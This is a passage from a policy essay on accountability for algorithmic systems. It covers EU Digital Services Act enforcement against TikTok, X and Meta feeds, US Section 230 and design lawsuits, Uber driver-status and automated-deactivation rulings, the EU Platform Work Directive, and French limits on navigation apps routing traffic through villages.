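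A feed's operator can have the same kind of duty to look for harm and take reasonable steps to reduce it. The duty falls on the company, so a regulator does not have to trace the harm to a particular engineer. This leaves Thompson's question about individuals unanswered, but it makes it much harder for a company to escape responsibility by pointing to the number of people involved.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

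Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including their recommender systems. They must do this at least once a year and before launching any feature likely to have a critical effect on those risks. The risks include the spread of illegal content and damage to fundamental rights, elections, public health, children and people's mental well-being. Article 35 requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against these risks, which can include changing the algorithm.

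The European Commission enforces these rules on the largest platforms and can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover. To do so, it must show that the company broke the rules intentionally or negligently. Under Article 54, users can also seek compensation for losses, though they would have to prove that a breach caused them.

Other articles give users and researchers some information and choice. Article 27 makes platforms state the main parameters of their ranking and explain why some matter more than others. They don't have to publish the actual weights, so X's August release went further than the law requires in that respect. Article 38 makes them offer a feed without profiling, the option that very few TikTok users seem to choose. Article 40 lets regulators demand data and explanations of how an algorithm works, and gives researchers who study systemic risks a way to get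 data.

The operator therefore still sets the feed's objective, but it must try to foresee the effects and correct the bad ones. It can meet these duties even if the feed causes harm, provided it assessed the risk properly and took sensible precautions. It can also breach them before anyone has shown that a particular user was harmed.

### The case against TikTok

The Commission has been investigating TikTok since early 2024 and issued three sets of preliminary findings about its design in 2026. The first, on 6 February, covered features such as infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised feed. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok disregarded signs of compulsive use when assessing risks, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often people open it. The Commission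 also thought users could too easily dismiss TikTok's tools for limiting screen time. TikTok called the findings "categorically false", according to Daher's *TikTok to challenge “categorically false” DSA addictive design findings* (2026).

The second set, on 24 July, was about minors' accounts. Users aged 16 or 17 can make their accounts public, and TikTok may then recommend their videos to anyone. In *Commission preliminary finds TikTok in breach of Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission considers that TikTok should stop recommending minors' videos in the For You feed and, by default, show them only to people the minor has accepted.

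The findings of 6 November concern the algorithm itself. The Commission's preliminary view is that TikTok did not adequately assess how the feed could draw people into "rabbit holes", where watching videos about sadness or body image brings up more of the same. It also thinks TikTok's safeguards don't work well enough. According to the Society for Computers & Law, the Commission found that TikTok's efforts to vary what people see don't sufficiently reduce how often similar videos appear.

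The Commission suggested that TikTok stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find, and test the algorithm regularly. AFP's *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' design of For You feed* (2026) reports that a senior EU official admitted the target was TikTok's engagement-based business model.

An invented example shows why viewing time matters so much. Suppose a feed scores each video by the share of it that the user will probably watch, minus the probability that the user will tap "not interested". A video about extreme dieting scores 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, and a cooking video scores 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48, so the dieting video comes first. Without viewing time, the scores become −0.3 and −0.02, and the cooking video comes first. Doubling the weight on "not interested" would also put the cooking video first, by 0.46 to 0.30, and TikTok could keep viewing time as a signal. A test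 on real users could compare this remedy with the Commission's suggestion.

TikTok rejects the November findings. It told Reuters that the Commission's statements "distort our platform's architecture", according to Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA*. TikTok hasn't published the weights that would let outsiders judge that claim.

All three sets of findings are preliminary, so none establishes that TikTok broke the law. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply, and the Commission must consult the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, before it decides. A company can also offer binding commitments to settle a case. TikTok did that in December 2025, when it promised to improve its public archive of advertisements, according to eucrim.

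The first half of the Commission's November case is probably easier to prove than the second. Someone who already has an eating disorder may look for videos about dieting, so it is hard to work out how much the feed adds. That uncertainty is a reason for TikTok to study the risk, and it may be at fault if it didn't. But the uncertainty also makes it harder to say which measures would be effective, because nobody knows how much harm there is to reduce.

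### X and Meta

In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, its only fine against a social network so far, for deceptive blue checkmarks, an inadequate advertising archive and denying researchers effective access to public data. The fine did not concern ranking. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that in July the Commission approved X's plan to comply. X is still asking the EU's General Court to annul the December decision. *EU vows to defend its stand against X* (Cook and Chan, 2026) reports that the US Justice Department applied in September to support X's case.

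The European Commission has been investigating X's ranking since December 2023. On 26 January 2026 it widened the investigation to cover all the systemic risks of X's recommender systems, including the effect of switching to a recommender based on Grok, according to CGTN's *EU investigates Grok and X's recommender systems* (2026). The same day, it opened a separate case about Grok, the chatbot built into X, which users had used to produce sexualised images of real people. In *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission says it will examine whether X submitted the required risk report before adding Grok's functions to the platform.

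Meta faces several cases. On 10 July 2026 the Commission preliminarily found the design of Facebook and Instagram addictive, for much the same reasons as TikTok's (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*, 2026). The Commission wants Meta to turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommendations "less engagement-oriented", according to Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026). In April it had also preliminarily found that Meta does too little to keep out children under 13 (Digital Watch, *Meta faces EU Digital Services Act breach finding over under-13 access*).

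Meta settled another part of the Commission's case on 30 November, when its promise to make illegal content easier to report became binding. Users had needed 11 to 20 clicks to reach the reporting tool and will need two. The investigation into how Meta treats political content continues, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*.

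*Soziale Medien*, from the German news site inSüdthüringen, reports that by early December 2026 the Commission had made preliminary findings in 20 cases and fined three companies. Two of them were the online shops AliExpress, which it fined €550 million, and Temu, which it fined €200 million. No company had yet paid a fine under the Act for the way a social feed ranks posts. The Commission tells critics who find it hesitant that its decisions must survive in court and that it wants better services, not fines for their own sake. The reporting change is a modest example of this approach working.

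But slow enforcement can make delay profitable. Suppose a company has a worldwide turnover of €100 billion, and a safer feed would cost it €2.5 billion a year in European advertising. The maximum fine would be €6 billion, so the company would save more than the fine by delaying the change for about two years and five months. The Commission had been investigating TikTok for longer than that when it issued the November findings.

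Once the Commission has made a final decision, it can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover. In this example they could reach €5 billion a year, twice what the company saves by keeping the old feed. The length of an investigation may therefore matter more to a company than the size of the fine at the end.

### Whose speech is a ranking?

The United States has no federal law like the Digital Services Act, so users and states mainly have to sue to hold platforms responsible. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 blocks many of these lawsuits. It bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided, so a person defamed in a Facebook post can sue the author but generally not Facebook. For years, courts mostly applied this protection to recommendations too, reasoning that a publisher's job includes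 deciding what to put in front of readers.

The Supreme Court complicated this in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a decision on Florida and Texas laws that limited how large platforms could remove or demote posts. The justices sent both cases back to the lower courts, but the majority wrote that a platform expresses itself when it selects and orders other people's posts under its own content rules, much as a newspaper editor does. The First Amendment, which protects free speech, would then limit what a state can order the platform to show. The majority left open whether this applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour.

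Eight weeks later, a federal appeals court used that reasoning against a platform. Nylah Anderson, a ten-year-old from Pennsylvania, had died after trying a choking "challenge" from a video that TikTok recommended to her. In *Anderson v. TikTok*, the court held that if TikTok's recommendations are its own speech, Section 230 doesn't protect them, because it covers only information from someone else. The ruling let her mother's lawsuit go forward but did not decide whether TikTok was liable for the death.

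Other courts have disagreed. In 2025, another federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit brought by the daughter of a victim of the 2015 shooting at a Black church in Charleston. She argued that Facebook's algorithm had helped to radicalise the gunman. The court treated the ordering of posts as part of publishing, which Section 230 protects. A New York appeals court took a similar view that year in lawsuits over the 2022 shooting at a Buffalo supermarket. It added that the companies would win even if ranking counted as their own speech, because the First Amendment would then protect it.

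That last step does not always hold, because people can be liable for what they say, for example if they defame someone. But it leaves injured users with few ways to hold a company liable. The company can argue in one case that its feed expresses its editorial judgement and in another that the feed merely passes on what others wrote.

A company that argues its feed simply gives people what they want weakens its free-speech claim, because *Moody* left open whether such a feed is protected speech. If the company stresses its own choices instead, it strengthens that claim but risks losing Section 230 protection in courts that follow *Anderson*. Most feeds both predict users' behaviour and apply content rules and weights that employees chose.

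### Lawsuits over design

Many plaintiffs have tried to avoid the question by suing over a platform's design instead of its content. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge overseeing a large group of these lawsuits, let claims about missing parental controls and weak age checks proceed. But she held that Section 230 barred claims about using algorithms to promote addictive engagement.

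Plaintiffs had more success in 2026. On 25 and 26 March, courts issued two rulings against Meta and Alphabet, the parent of Google and YouTube, according to Leibniz-HBI's *Meta and Alphabet Are Liable for Addictive Design* (2026). In September, TikTok avoided a trial by agreeing to pay Alabama at least $100 million and to introduce time limits and other restrictions for teenagers, AFP reports.

In the largest settlement, Meta agreed in August to pay nearly $16.7 billion to a majority of US states, according to a report by the German news agency DPA in TechCentral.ie's *Meta bows to EU pressure, pledges two-click reporting of illegal content*. The states had accused Meta of deliberately hooking children and hiding its own research on the harm. If that figure is right, the settlement is larger than the maximum EU fine Meta could face for one breach, which the same report puts at over €12 billion.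 The settlement is also many times the €870 million that the Commission has fined all companies combined under the Act.

Settlements do not establish what caused the alleged harm. A company may pay because it expects to lose, or because a trial would be expensive and make embarrassing documents public. Neither the amount paid nor the time limits for teenagers show how much of the alleged harm came from the ranking and how much from notifications or endless scrolling.

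US states are also passing laws about platform design. In the week of the Commission's November findings, Google, Meta and TikTok sued California over a law that bars platforms from giving users under 16 access to "addictive features", according to Engadget's *The EU accuses TikTok's 'rabbit hole' algorithm of breaching its content rules*.

### Can anyone check a risk assessment?

The European approach depends on companies writing honest assessments of themselves. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) found that X had produced three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok. One report called the spread of child sexual abuse material a "low risk item". She argues that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X or a related system, and that platforms can't be free to choose which of their services to assess.

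Vergnolle noticed the omission just by reading X's reports. Claims about a risk that a company does mention are much harder to check. If TikTok reported that few users fall into rabbit holes, an outsider would need to know how it defined a rabbit hole and which users it counted to check the claim. The Act requires a yearly independent audit, but the platform chooses and pays the auditor.

The Commission can look beyond a company's reports. In the February case it also used TikTok's internal data, and so could ask why the company had left out night-time use. Comparing reports over several years can help too. On 3 December the Commission issued preliminary findings about scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. It pointed to evidence that the risk had stayed much the same through Meta's first four annual reports, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accuses Meta of failing to curb scam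 ads under digital rules*. That gives Meta something specific to explain, though it doesn't prove that Meta did nothing, because scammers adapt. Meta "firmly" rejects the findings and says it took down 159 million such ads in the past year, as WPXI's *EU regulator calls on Meta to overhaul how it handles scam ads* reports.

Researchers have had trouble getting even public data. The Commission has fined X over this, and in October 2025 it preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made access too burdensome. Since the end of that month, approved researchers have also been able to apply for data that isn't public. That data would help, but researchers studying feeds also need a record of when the ranking changed. Without one, they could repeat the problem with the 2020 Facebook experiment, in which emergency measures changed the algorithm halfway through.

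The best check would be an experiment. A platform could stop using viewing time to rank videos for a random group of users for three months, then measure how often they saw clusters of videos about self-harm or dieting and whether they felt better or worse. If the platform had to register the plan in advance and give approved researchers the results, it couldn't hide unwelcome findings. Twitter kept a random group on a chronological feed for years, so a long comparison is practical. The experiment would still miss effects on people outside the group, such as creators who change their videos to suit the algorithm.

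### Government power over ranking

A government that can order changes to a feed can affect what people read. In the TikTok case, the Commission is asking for a feed that shows some lawful videos less often. The Act's list of risks also includes harm to "civic discourse", a phrase vague enough to cover almost any ranking of political posts. The Commission is both a regulator and a political body, led by people whom governments nominate.

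The November suggestions don't specify which opinions TikTok should favour. A rule against using viewing time would apply equally to videos about sadness, football and tax, but it would affect some more than others. In the Twitter study by Milli and colleagues, a feed based on users' stated preferences showed them less from their political opponents, so a rule about signals can unintentionally change which views people see. Such a rule is still much safer than an order to demote a subject or a party, because officials can't easily predict whom it will help.

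The investigation of Meta's political content shows that a regulator can also object when a platform shows people too little of something. Facebook decided in 2021 to make politics less prominent without giving users a say. Keeping governments away from ranking would leave such decisions to the company, and Zuckerberg has the final say at Meta.

Court review is the main protection against abuse, and X is using it. But a company can't normally challenge preliminary findings in court, because they aren't a final decision. The Commission publishes them together with the changes it wants, and the company could be fined up to 6% of turnover, so it may well redesign its feed before any judge has looked at the evidence. Verfassungsblog raises the question of whether the findings against Meta were lawful and what purpose they serve.

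The pressure is at least public, whereas governments can also pressure platforms privately. Two American states accused the Biden administration of doing this over posts about Covid and elections. In 2024 the Supreme Court rejected their case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government's contacts had caused the platforms to restrict their posts. A published finding with reasons is easier to contest than private pressure. Once its case against TikTok is over, the Commission could also publish how it tested the feed, since it would then matter less if TikTok gamed that test.

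## Who answers for dispatch and routes

Courts have much more practice at deciding who controls a driver than who controls a feed. In employment law, a person's rights often depend on whether a company directs the work. People who work under someone else's direction may have a right to a minimum wage and paid leave, while the law gives little protection to people who run their own businesses, set their prices and bear the risks. When a ride-hailing company says it only supplies software, it is claiming that it doesn't control its drivers, and judges can compare that claim with what the app does. They don't need to know whether anyone at the company foresaw a particular assignment, so the responsibility gap is less of an obstacle than it is with feeds.

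### Uber v Aslam

In 2016, an employment tribunal heard a test case that two London drivers, Yaseen Aslam and James Farrar, had brought against Uber. They argued that they were "workers", a category in British law that covers employees and also some self-employed people who personally do work for a business that isn't simply their customer. Uber replied that it was a technology provider and booking agent, that each ride was a contract between driver and passenger, and that the 20% it kept was a fee for its services. It also stressed that drivers chose when and how much to work.

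Uber lost at every stage, and the UK Supreme Court's summary of the final judgment, *Uber BV and others (Appellants) v Aslam and others (Respondents)* (2021), gives the reasons. The court held that judges shouldn't start from the written contracts. The law exists to protect people who have little say over their pay and conditions, and an employer with more bargaining power could otherwise use the contract to remove that protection.

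The judges looked instead at what happened once a driver had logged on. Uber set the fare, which drivers could not exceed, and imposed the contract terms. The app logged drivers off for ten minutes if they declined or cancelled too many trips, and drivers whose ratings stayed too low eventually lost their accounts. Uber also kept drivers from building their own customer base by restricting their contact with passengers. In practice, drivers could earn more only by working longer hours while meeting Uber's standards.

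Several of these findings concern software, which an operator can rewrite. Uber said the ruling applied to "a small group of drivers using the Uber app in 2016" and that it had since changed its business, according to *Landmark ruling for gig economy*, a commentary by the law firm Stevens & Bolton. A company could stop logging drivers off and influence them through prices and bonuses instead. A court that looked mainly for penalties might then find less control, even if drivers behaved in much the same way.

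Dutch courts have disagreed, on similar facts, about whether Uber drivers are employees. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court found that they were, and the official summary of its ruling, *ECLI:NL:RBAMS:2021:5029* (2021), uses the phrase "modern employer authority". On 27 January 2026 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal found that the drivers in the case before it were not employees. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026), a record kept by an EU research agency, reports that the judges pointed to the drivers' investment in their own cars, their freedom to choose their hours and refuse rides, and their financial risk. Many also worked for several platforms. The court added that other Uber drivers might still be employees.

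The Dutch case was about full employment and the British one about a broader category, so the rulings conflict less than they seem to. But they do treat drivers' freedom to refuse trips differently. Whether that freedom is a sign of independence depends on how refusing affects the driver, and Uber's records are the best evidence of that.

### Demanding an explanation

British "workers" can't claim unfair dismissal, because only employees have that right. Some drivers whose accounts Uber had closed over suspected fraud instead sued under data protection law in Amsterdam, where Uber has its European headquarters. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company generally may not let software alone make a decision that seriously affects someone. The person can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind such a decision.

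On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal largely ruled for the drivers in three cases against Uber and a rival, Ola. Worker Info Exchange, by then directed by Farrar, supported the claims and later helped with the Oxford pay study. Uber said that staff in Kraków had reviewed each suspected fraud, but the court found no evidence that this was "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear. The court also found no example of the team talking to a blocked driver before deciding whether to close the account, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*.

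The court also counted the assignment of rides and the calculation of prices as automated decisions. The judges reasoned that the system determines what a driver can earn because it applies to every passenger, even though the price of one trip makes little difference. In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a legal commentary on the three rulings, Metikoš (2023) reports that the companies had to disclose which factors the software used and their relative weight at an aggregate level. Trade secrets could justify withholding only some details.

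Uber maintained that people had made the decisions, and said the rulings concerned only a few British drivers. In October 2023 another judge found that Uber still hadn't given two drivers a proper explanation. According to the drivers' union ADCU's statement *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, Uber had supplied more information about the human review but nothing about the automated part. The €584,000 penalty covered 146 days at €4,000 a day. The judge thought this could be enough to make Uber comply, though at that rate a full year's delay would cost only about €1.5 million.

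Metikoš criticises the court for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions. A driver could lose that right if a person made the final decision, even if that person relied heavily on the software's score. A company that improved its human review could therefore owe drivers less explanation.

The largest penalty so far came in August 2026, when the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €825 million. CNIL, the French regulator that passed on the complaint, says in *Automated decisions* (2026) that software temporarily blocked drivers suspected of fraud. It also blocked drivers with low ratings, some of them permanently, with no human involvement. Uber is appealing. It denies ever automating permanent deactivations and says the suspensions were usually brief (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, Reuters).

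Even a brief suspension stops a driver's income, but the seriousness of the breach also depends on how many drivers it affected. Uber says it deactivated 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. The regulator has not published a total, according to The Next Web's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The decision came six years after the French complaint, which was made in 2020 on behalf of more than 170 drivers. The fine doesn't compensate the drivers, and a Swiss digital-rights group that helped them is preparing a separate lawsuit to seek compensation.

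### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, is meant to make such disputes easier for drivers to win. If the facts indicate that a platform directs and controls someone's work, courts must presume the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Those facts can include the use of automated systems to organise the work. For contracts that already existed on 2 December 2026, the presumption applies only from that date.

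This changes who bears the burden of proof. Each country still keeps its own definition of employment, so a Dutch court could find that a driver who owns a car and works for several apps is self-employed.

The rules on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, monitor, pay or dismiss workers, don't depend on that outcome. Self-employed drivers too can ask which data the system uses, what its main parameters are and how much each one matters. The platform must explain how drivers' behaviour affects its decisions, and tell them before it makes changes that affect their working conditions. Once France has put these rules into law, a driver in Paris could ask whether the app was ignoring him because he had refused two trips. The London driver who wondered the same thing could not use them, since Britain has left the EU.

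Drivers can also get an explanation of any decision that software has "taken or supported", which closes the gap that Metikoš described. If a platform suspends or closes an account or refuses to pay for work, it must give written reasons. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account. The directive also bars platforms from collecting data on drivers who are off duty, monitoring drivers' private conversations or predicting whether they will take collective action.

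Platforms must also consult workers' representatives before they introduce automated systems or substantially change them, according to Human Rights Watch. Consultation lets drivers object to a system but not veto it. The directive defines workers' representatives as those who represent people with an employment relationship, so drivers whom a court considers self-employed may have less influence.

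Governments had until 2 December 2026 to put all this into national law. In late November Human Rights Watch counted three that had done so: Italy, Slovakia and Estonia. Eight, including Germany, hadn't published a draft. On the day of the deadline the European Commission urged countries to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", The Brussels Times reported. Until countries pass these laws, most drivers gain little, because a directive binds governments and people generally can't enforce it directly against a private company. The Commission can take late governments to court, but employers' groups have asked it to rewrite parts of the directive, and some governments may be waiting to see whether it does.

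The EU's AI Act overlaps with these rules. It treats AI systems as high-risk if they allocate tasks based on workers' individual behaviour or personal traits, or monitor and evaluate their performance. A dispatch system that learned which drivers tend to refuse distant pickups would probably meet this definition, while one that considered only the positions of cars might not. High-risk systems will need records of their operation and effective human oversight, and employers will have to tell workers about them. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027.

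In June 2026 the International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for work, adopted a global treaty on decent work in the platform economy, Convention No. 193. It will bind only the countries that ratify it.

### What a human reviewer can do

All these rules rely on human oversight, which is hard to apply to dispatch. Suppose a system makes 12,000 assignments an hour in a large city. If checking each one took a minute, the company would need 200 reviewers on duty, and passengers would wait longer.

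The reviewers also couldn't judge a match on its own, because changing one trip means changing others. By the time they had worked out the effects, the cars would have moved.

People can learn more by studying many assignments together. For example, they could check whether drivers who refuse a trip then wait longer for the next offer, or whether the system gives part-time drivers worse trips. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a similar problem that a court in Bologna considered in 2020. The delivery company Deliveroo gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even if they had been ill or on strike. The problem was clear from the rule, but nobody could have seen it in a single shift assignment.

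The directive requires platforms to evaluate the effects of their automated decisions at least every two years, which is slow for software that a company can change overnight. A platform would learn much sooner whether a major change had harmed anyone if it alternated between the old and new versions, as Lyft did to test its matching system.

Account closures are much easier for people to review. At two hours each, reviewing the 126 European drivers Uber says it deactivated for low ratings in 2021 would have taken one full-time employee a little over six weeks. At that scale, cost is a poor reason to leave the decision to software. Suspected fraud is harder to review because there may be far more cases and a company may want to act immediately, for example if a stranger seems to be using a driver's account. The directive doesn't exempt short suspensions, so a platform would need staff available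 at all hours.

Mistakes also seem common enough to justify the effort. Simet and Bacciarelli of Human Rights Watch cite the group's survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those had later been cleared. People with a grievance may have been more likely to answer, so the true rates could be lower.

A reviewer also needs the power to overrule the software. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told the Dutch courts that fraud-detection software with dozens of rules made the initial assessment and that two employees then made the final decision, following internal protocols. If a protocol requires staff to confirm whatever the software reports, their review adds no safeguard. The directive therefore requires reviewers to have the training and authority to override the system, and protects them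 from dismissal for doing so.

Regulators could ask how often reviewers overrule the software. A rate near zero might mean that the software is very accurate or that the reviewers approve everything. To find out which, a company could mix known false alarms in with the real cases and see how many the reviewers catch.

### Flexibility, prices and secrets

Platforms object that treating drivers as employees would take away drivers' freedom to choose their hours. Chen and colleagues found that drivers value this freedom highly. Employment law doesn't usually require fixed shifts, but a company that has to pay drivers for waiting time has a reason to limit how many of them wait.

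Several American states and cities have set minimum pay without making drivers employees, and New York City's rules provide a test of this argument. The formula the city introduced in 2019 divided a basic rate by the share of time that drivers spent with passengers. For a trip with a basic rate of $12, the minimum was $20 if drivers were busy 60% of the time and $24 if they were busy half the time. This gave Uber and Lyft a reason to keep drivers busy, and in 2024 both companies began locking some drivers out of their apps when demand was low.

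The lockouts support the platforms' prediction, though the companies could have accepted lower profits or raised fares instead. Drivers who got onto the app could earn more for each trip, but some could no longer work when they wanted to.

California voters approved Proposition 22 in November 2020, after a campaign during which Uber gave drivers more information about trips. The measure keeps drivers as independent contractors and guarantees them 120% of the local minimum wage, but only between accepting a trip and finishing it. Drivers can log on whenever they like, but the time they spend waiting for a trip is unpaid. In 2022, Washington State set minimum rates per mile and per minute and gave drivers a way to appeal against deactivation. The right to appeal offers some protection against dismissal but doesn't settle whether drivers are employees.

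The platforms also warn that paying drivers for waiting would raise fares. If a driver waits ten minutes for each trip and the law sets pay for waiting at $15 an hour, each trip would cost the company another $2.50. If the company passed all of that on, a $20 fare would rise to $22.50 and some passengers would stop riding, which would leave less work for drivers. How far fares rise depends on how much of the cost the company absorbs and whether it can reduce waiting through better dispatch. The objection is a good reason to set minimum pay carefully, but a weaker one for leaving all waiting unpaid, since that keeps fares low at the drivers' expense.

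Trade secrecy is the platforms' weakest objection to explaining pay and dispatch. The directive requires them to disclose the main parameters and their relative importance, but not their code. X has published actual weights for its feed and still competes with other networks. Platforms have a better case for keeping fraud detection secret, because a driver who knew the threshold for a suspicious detour could stay just below it. But a company can tell a driver which trip looked suspicious and why without publishing the threshold, and a regulator or court can examine the rest in confidence.

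### The town beside the main road

Navigation apps have fewer duties towards the people they affect, though France has gone further than most countries in creating some. In *Effets collatéraux du développement de Waze sur le réseau secondaire*, the deputy Janvier complained to the government that Waze was diverting motorists onto roads that normally carried little traffic. French law now forbids navigation services from promoting mass use of secondary roads to relieve roads built for heavy traffic, according to a government answer published by the Assemblée nationale, France's lower house. The services must also take account of all restrictions on heavy vehicles and rank the routes they suggest by environmental impact.

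Under a decree of August 2022, the authority responsible for traffic on a road can classify it as "secondary" if it isn't meant for heavy through traffic. The classification goes into a national map database, and route planners must avoid sending large numbers of drivers that way, according to the Assemblée nationale document. A mayor whose village lies beside a busy expressway therefore has an option beyond writing to Google.

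Under the rule, an app that sends each driver down a lane because it is fastest may not have "promoted" mass use of it, and somebody still has to decide how many cars are too many. Checking compliance also requires data that the town lacks. A draft decree, *Decree on the arrangements for implementing Article L.1513-3 of the Transport Code*, concerns how France's transport regulator would monitor whether navigation services and others meet their duties on road data. But checking that an app has loaded the right map wouldn't show how many drivers it had sent through a particular village.

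Outside such special rules, a town has little basis for a claim. It has no contract with the app, so it can't complain of bad service. It doesn't work for the company, so employment law doesn't apply. Data protection law lets motorists request the records of their own trips, but a town has no personal data. If it sued for the noise and damage, it would have to prove that the app had caused the extra traffic and that the company owed it a duty to prevent this. The motorists themselves have a right to use public roads.

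The Digital Services Act might help a little. Google Maps is one of the large platforms that must assess systemic risks under the Act, including harm to public health. Lawmakers were probably thinking of what users post there, such as reviews, but the rules also cover the design of a platform's algorithms, so the Commission could try to apply them to fumes from diverted traffic. Only the Commission could bring that case, however. The Act gives users a right to compensation, but the residents are harmed by other people's use of the app.

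Towns have used their power over roads to narrow streets and lower speed limits, but this puts the burden of correcting the route on the town and its residents. Requiring the apps to disclose traffic figures would be a small burden by comparison. Google could count how many drivers it directs along a given street each hour and publish the number without identifying anyone. If a mayor could request that count for the month before and the month after a complaint, the town would at least know whether the app was responsible for the traffic and whether the company had done anything about it.
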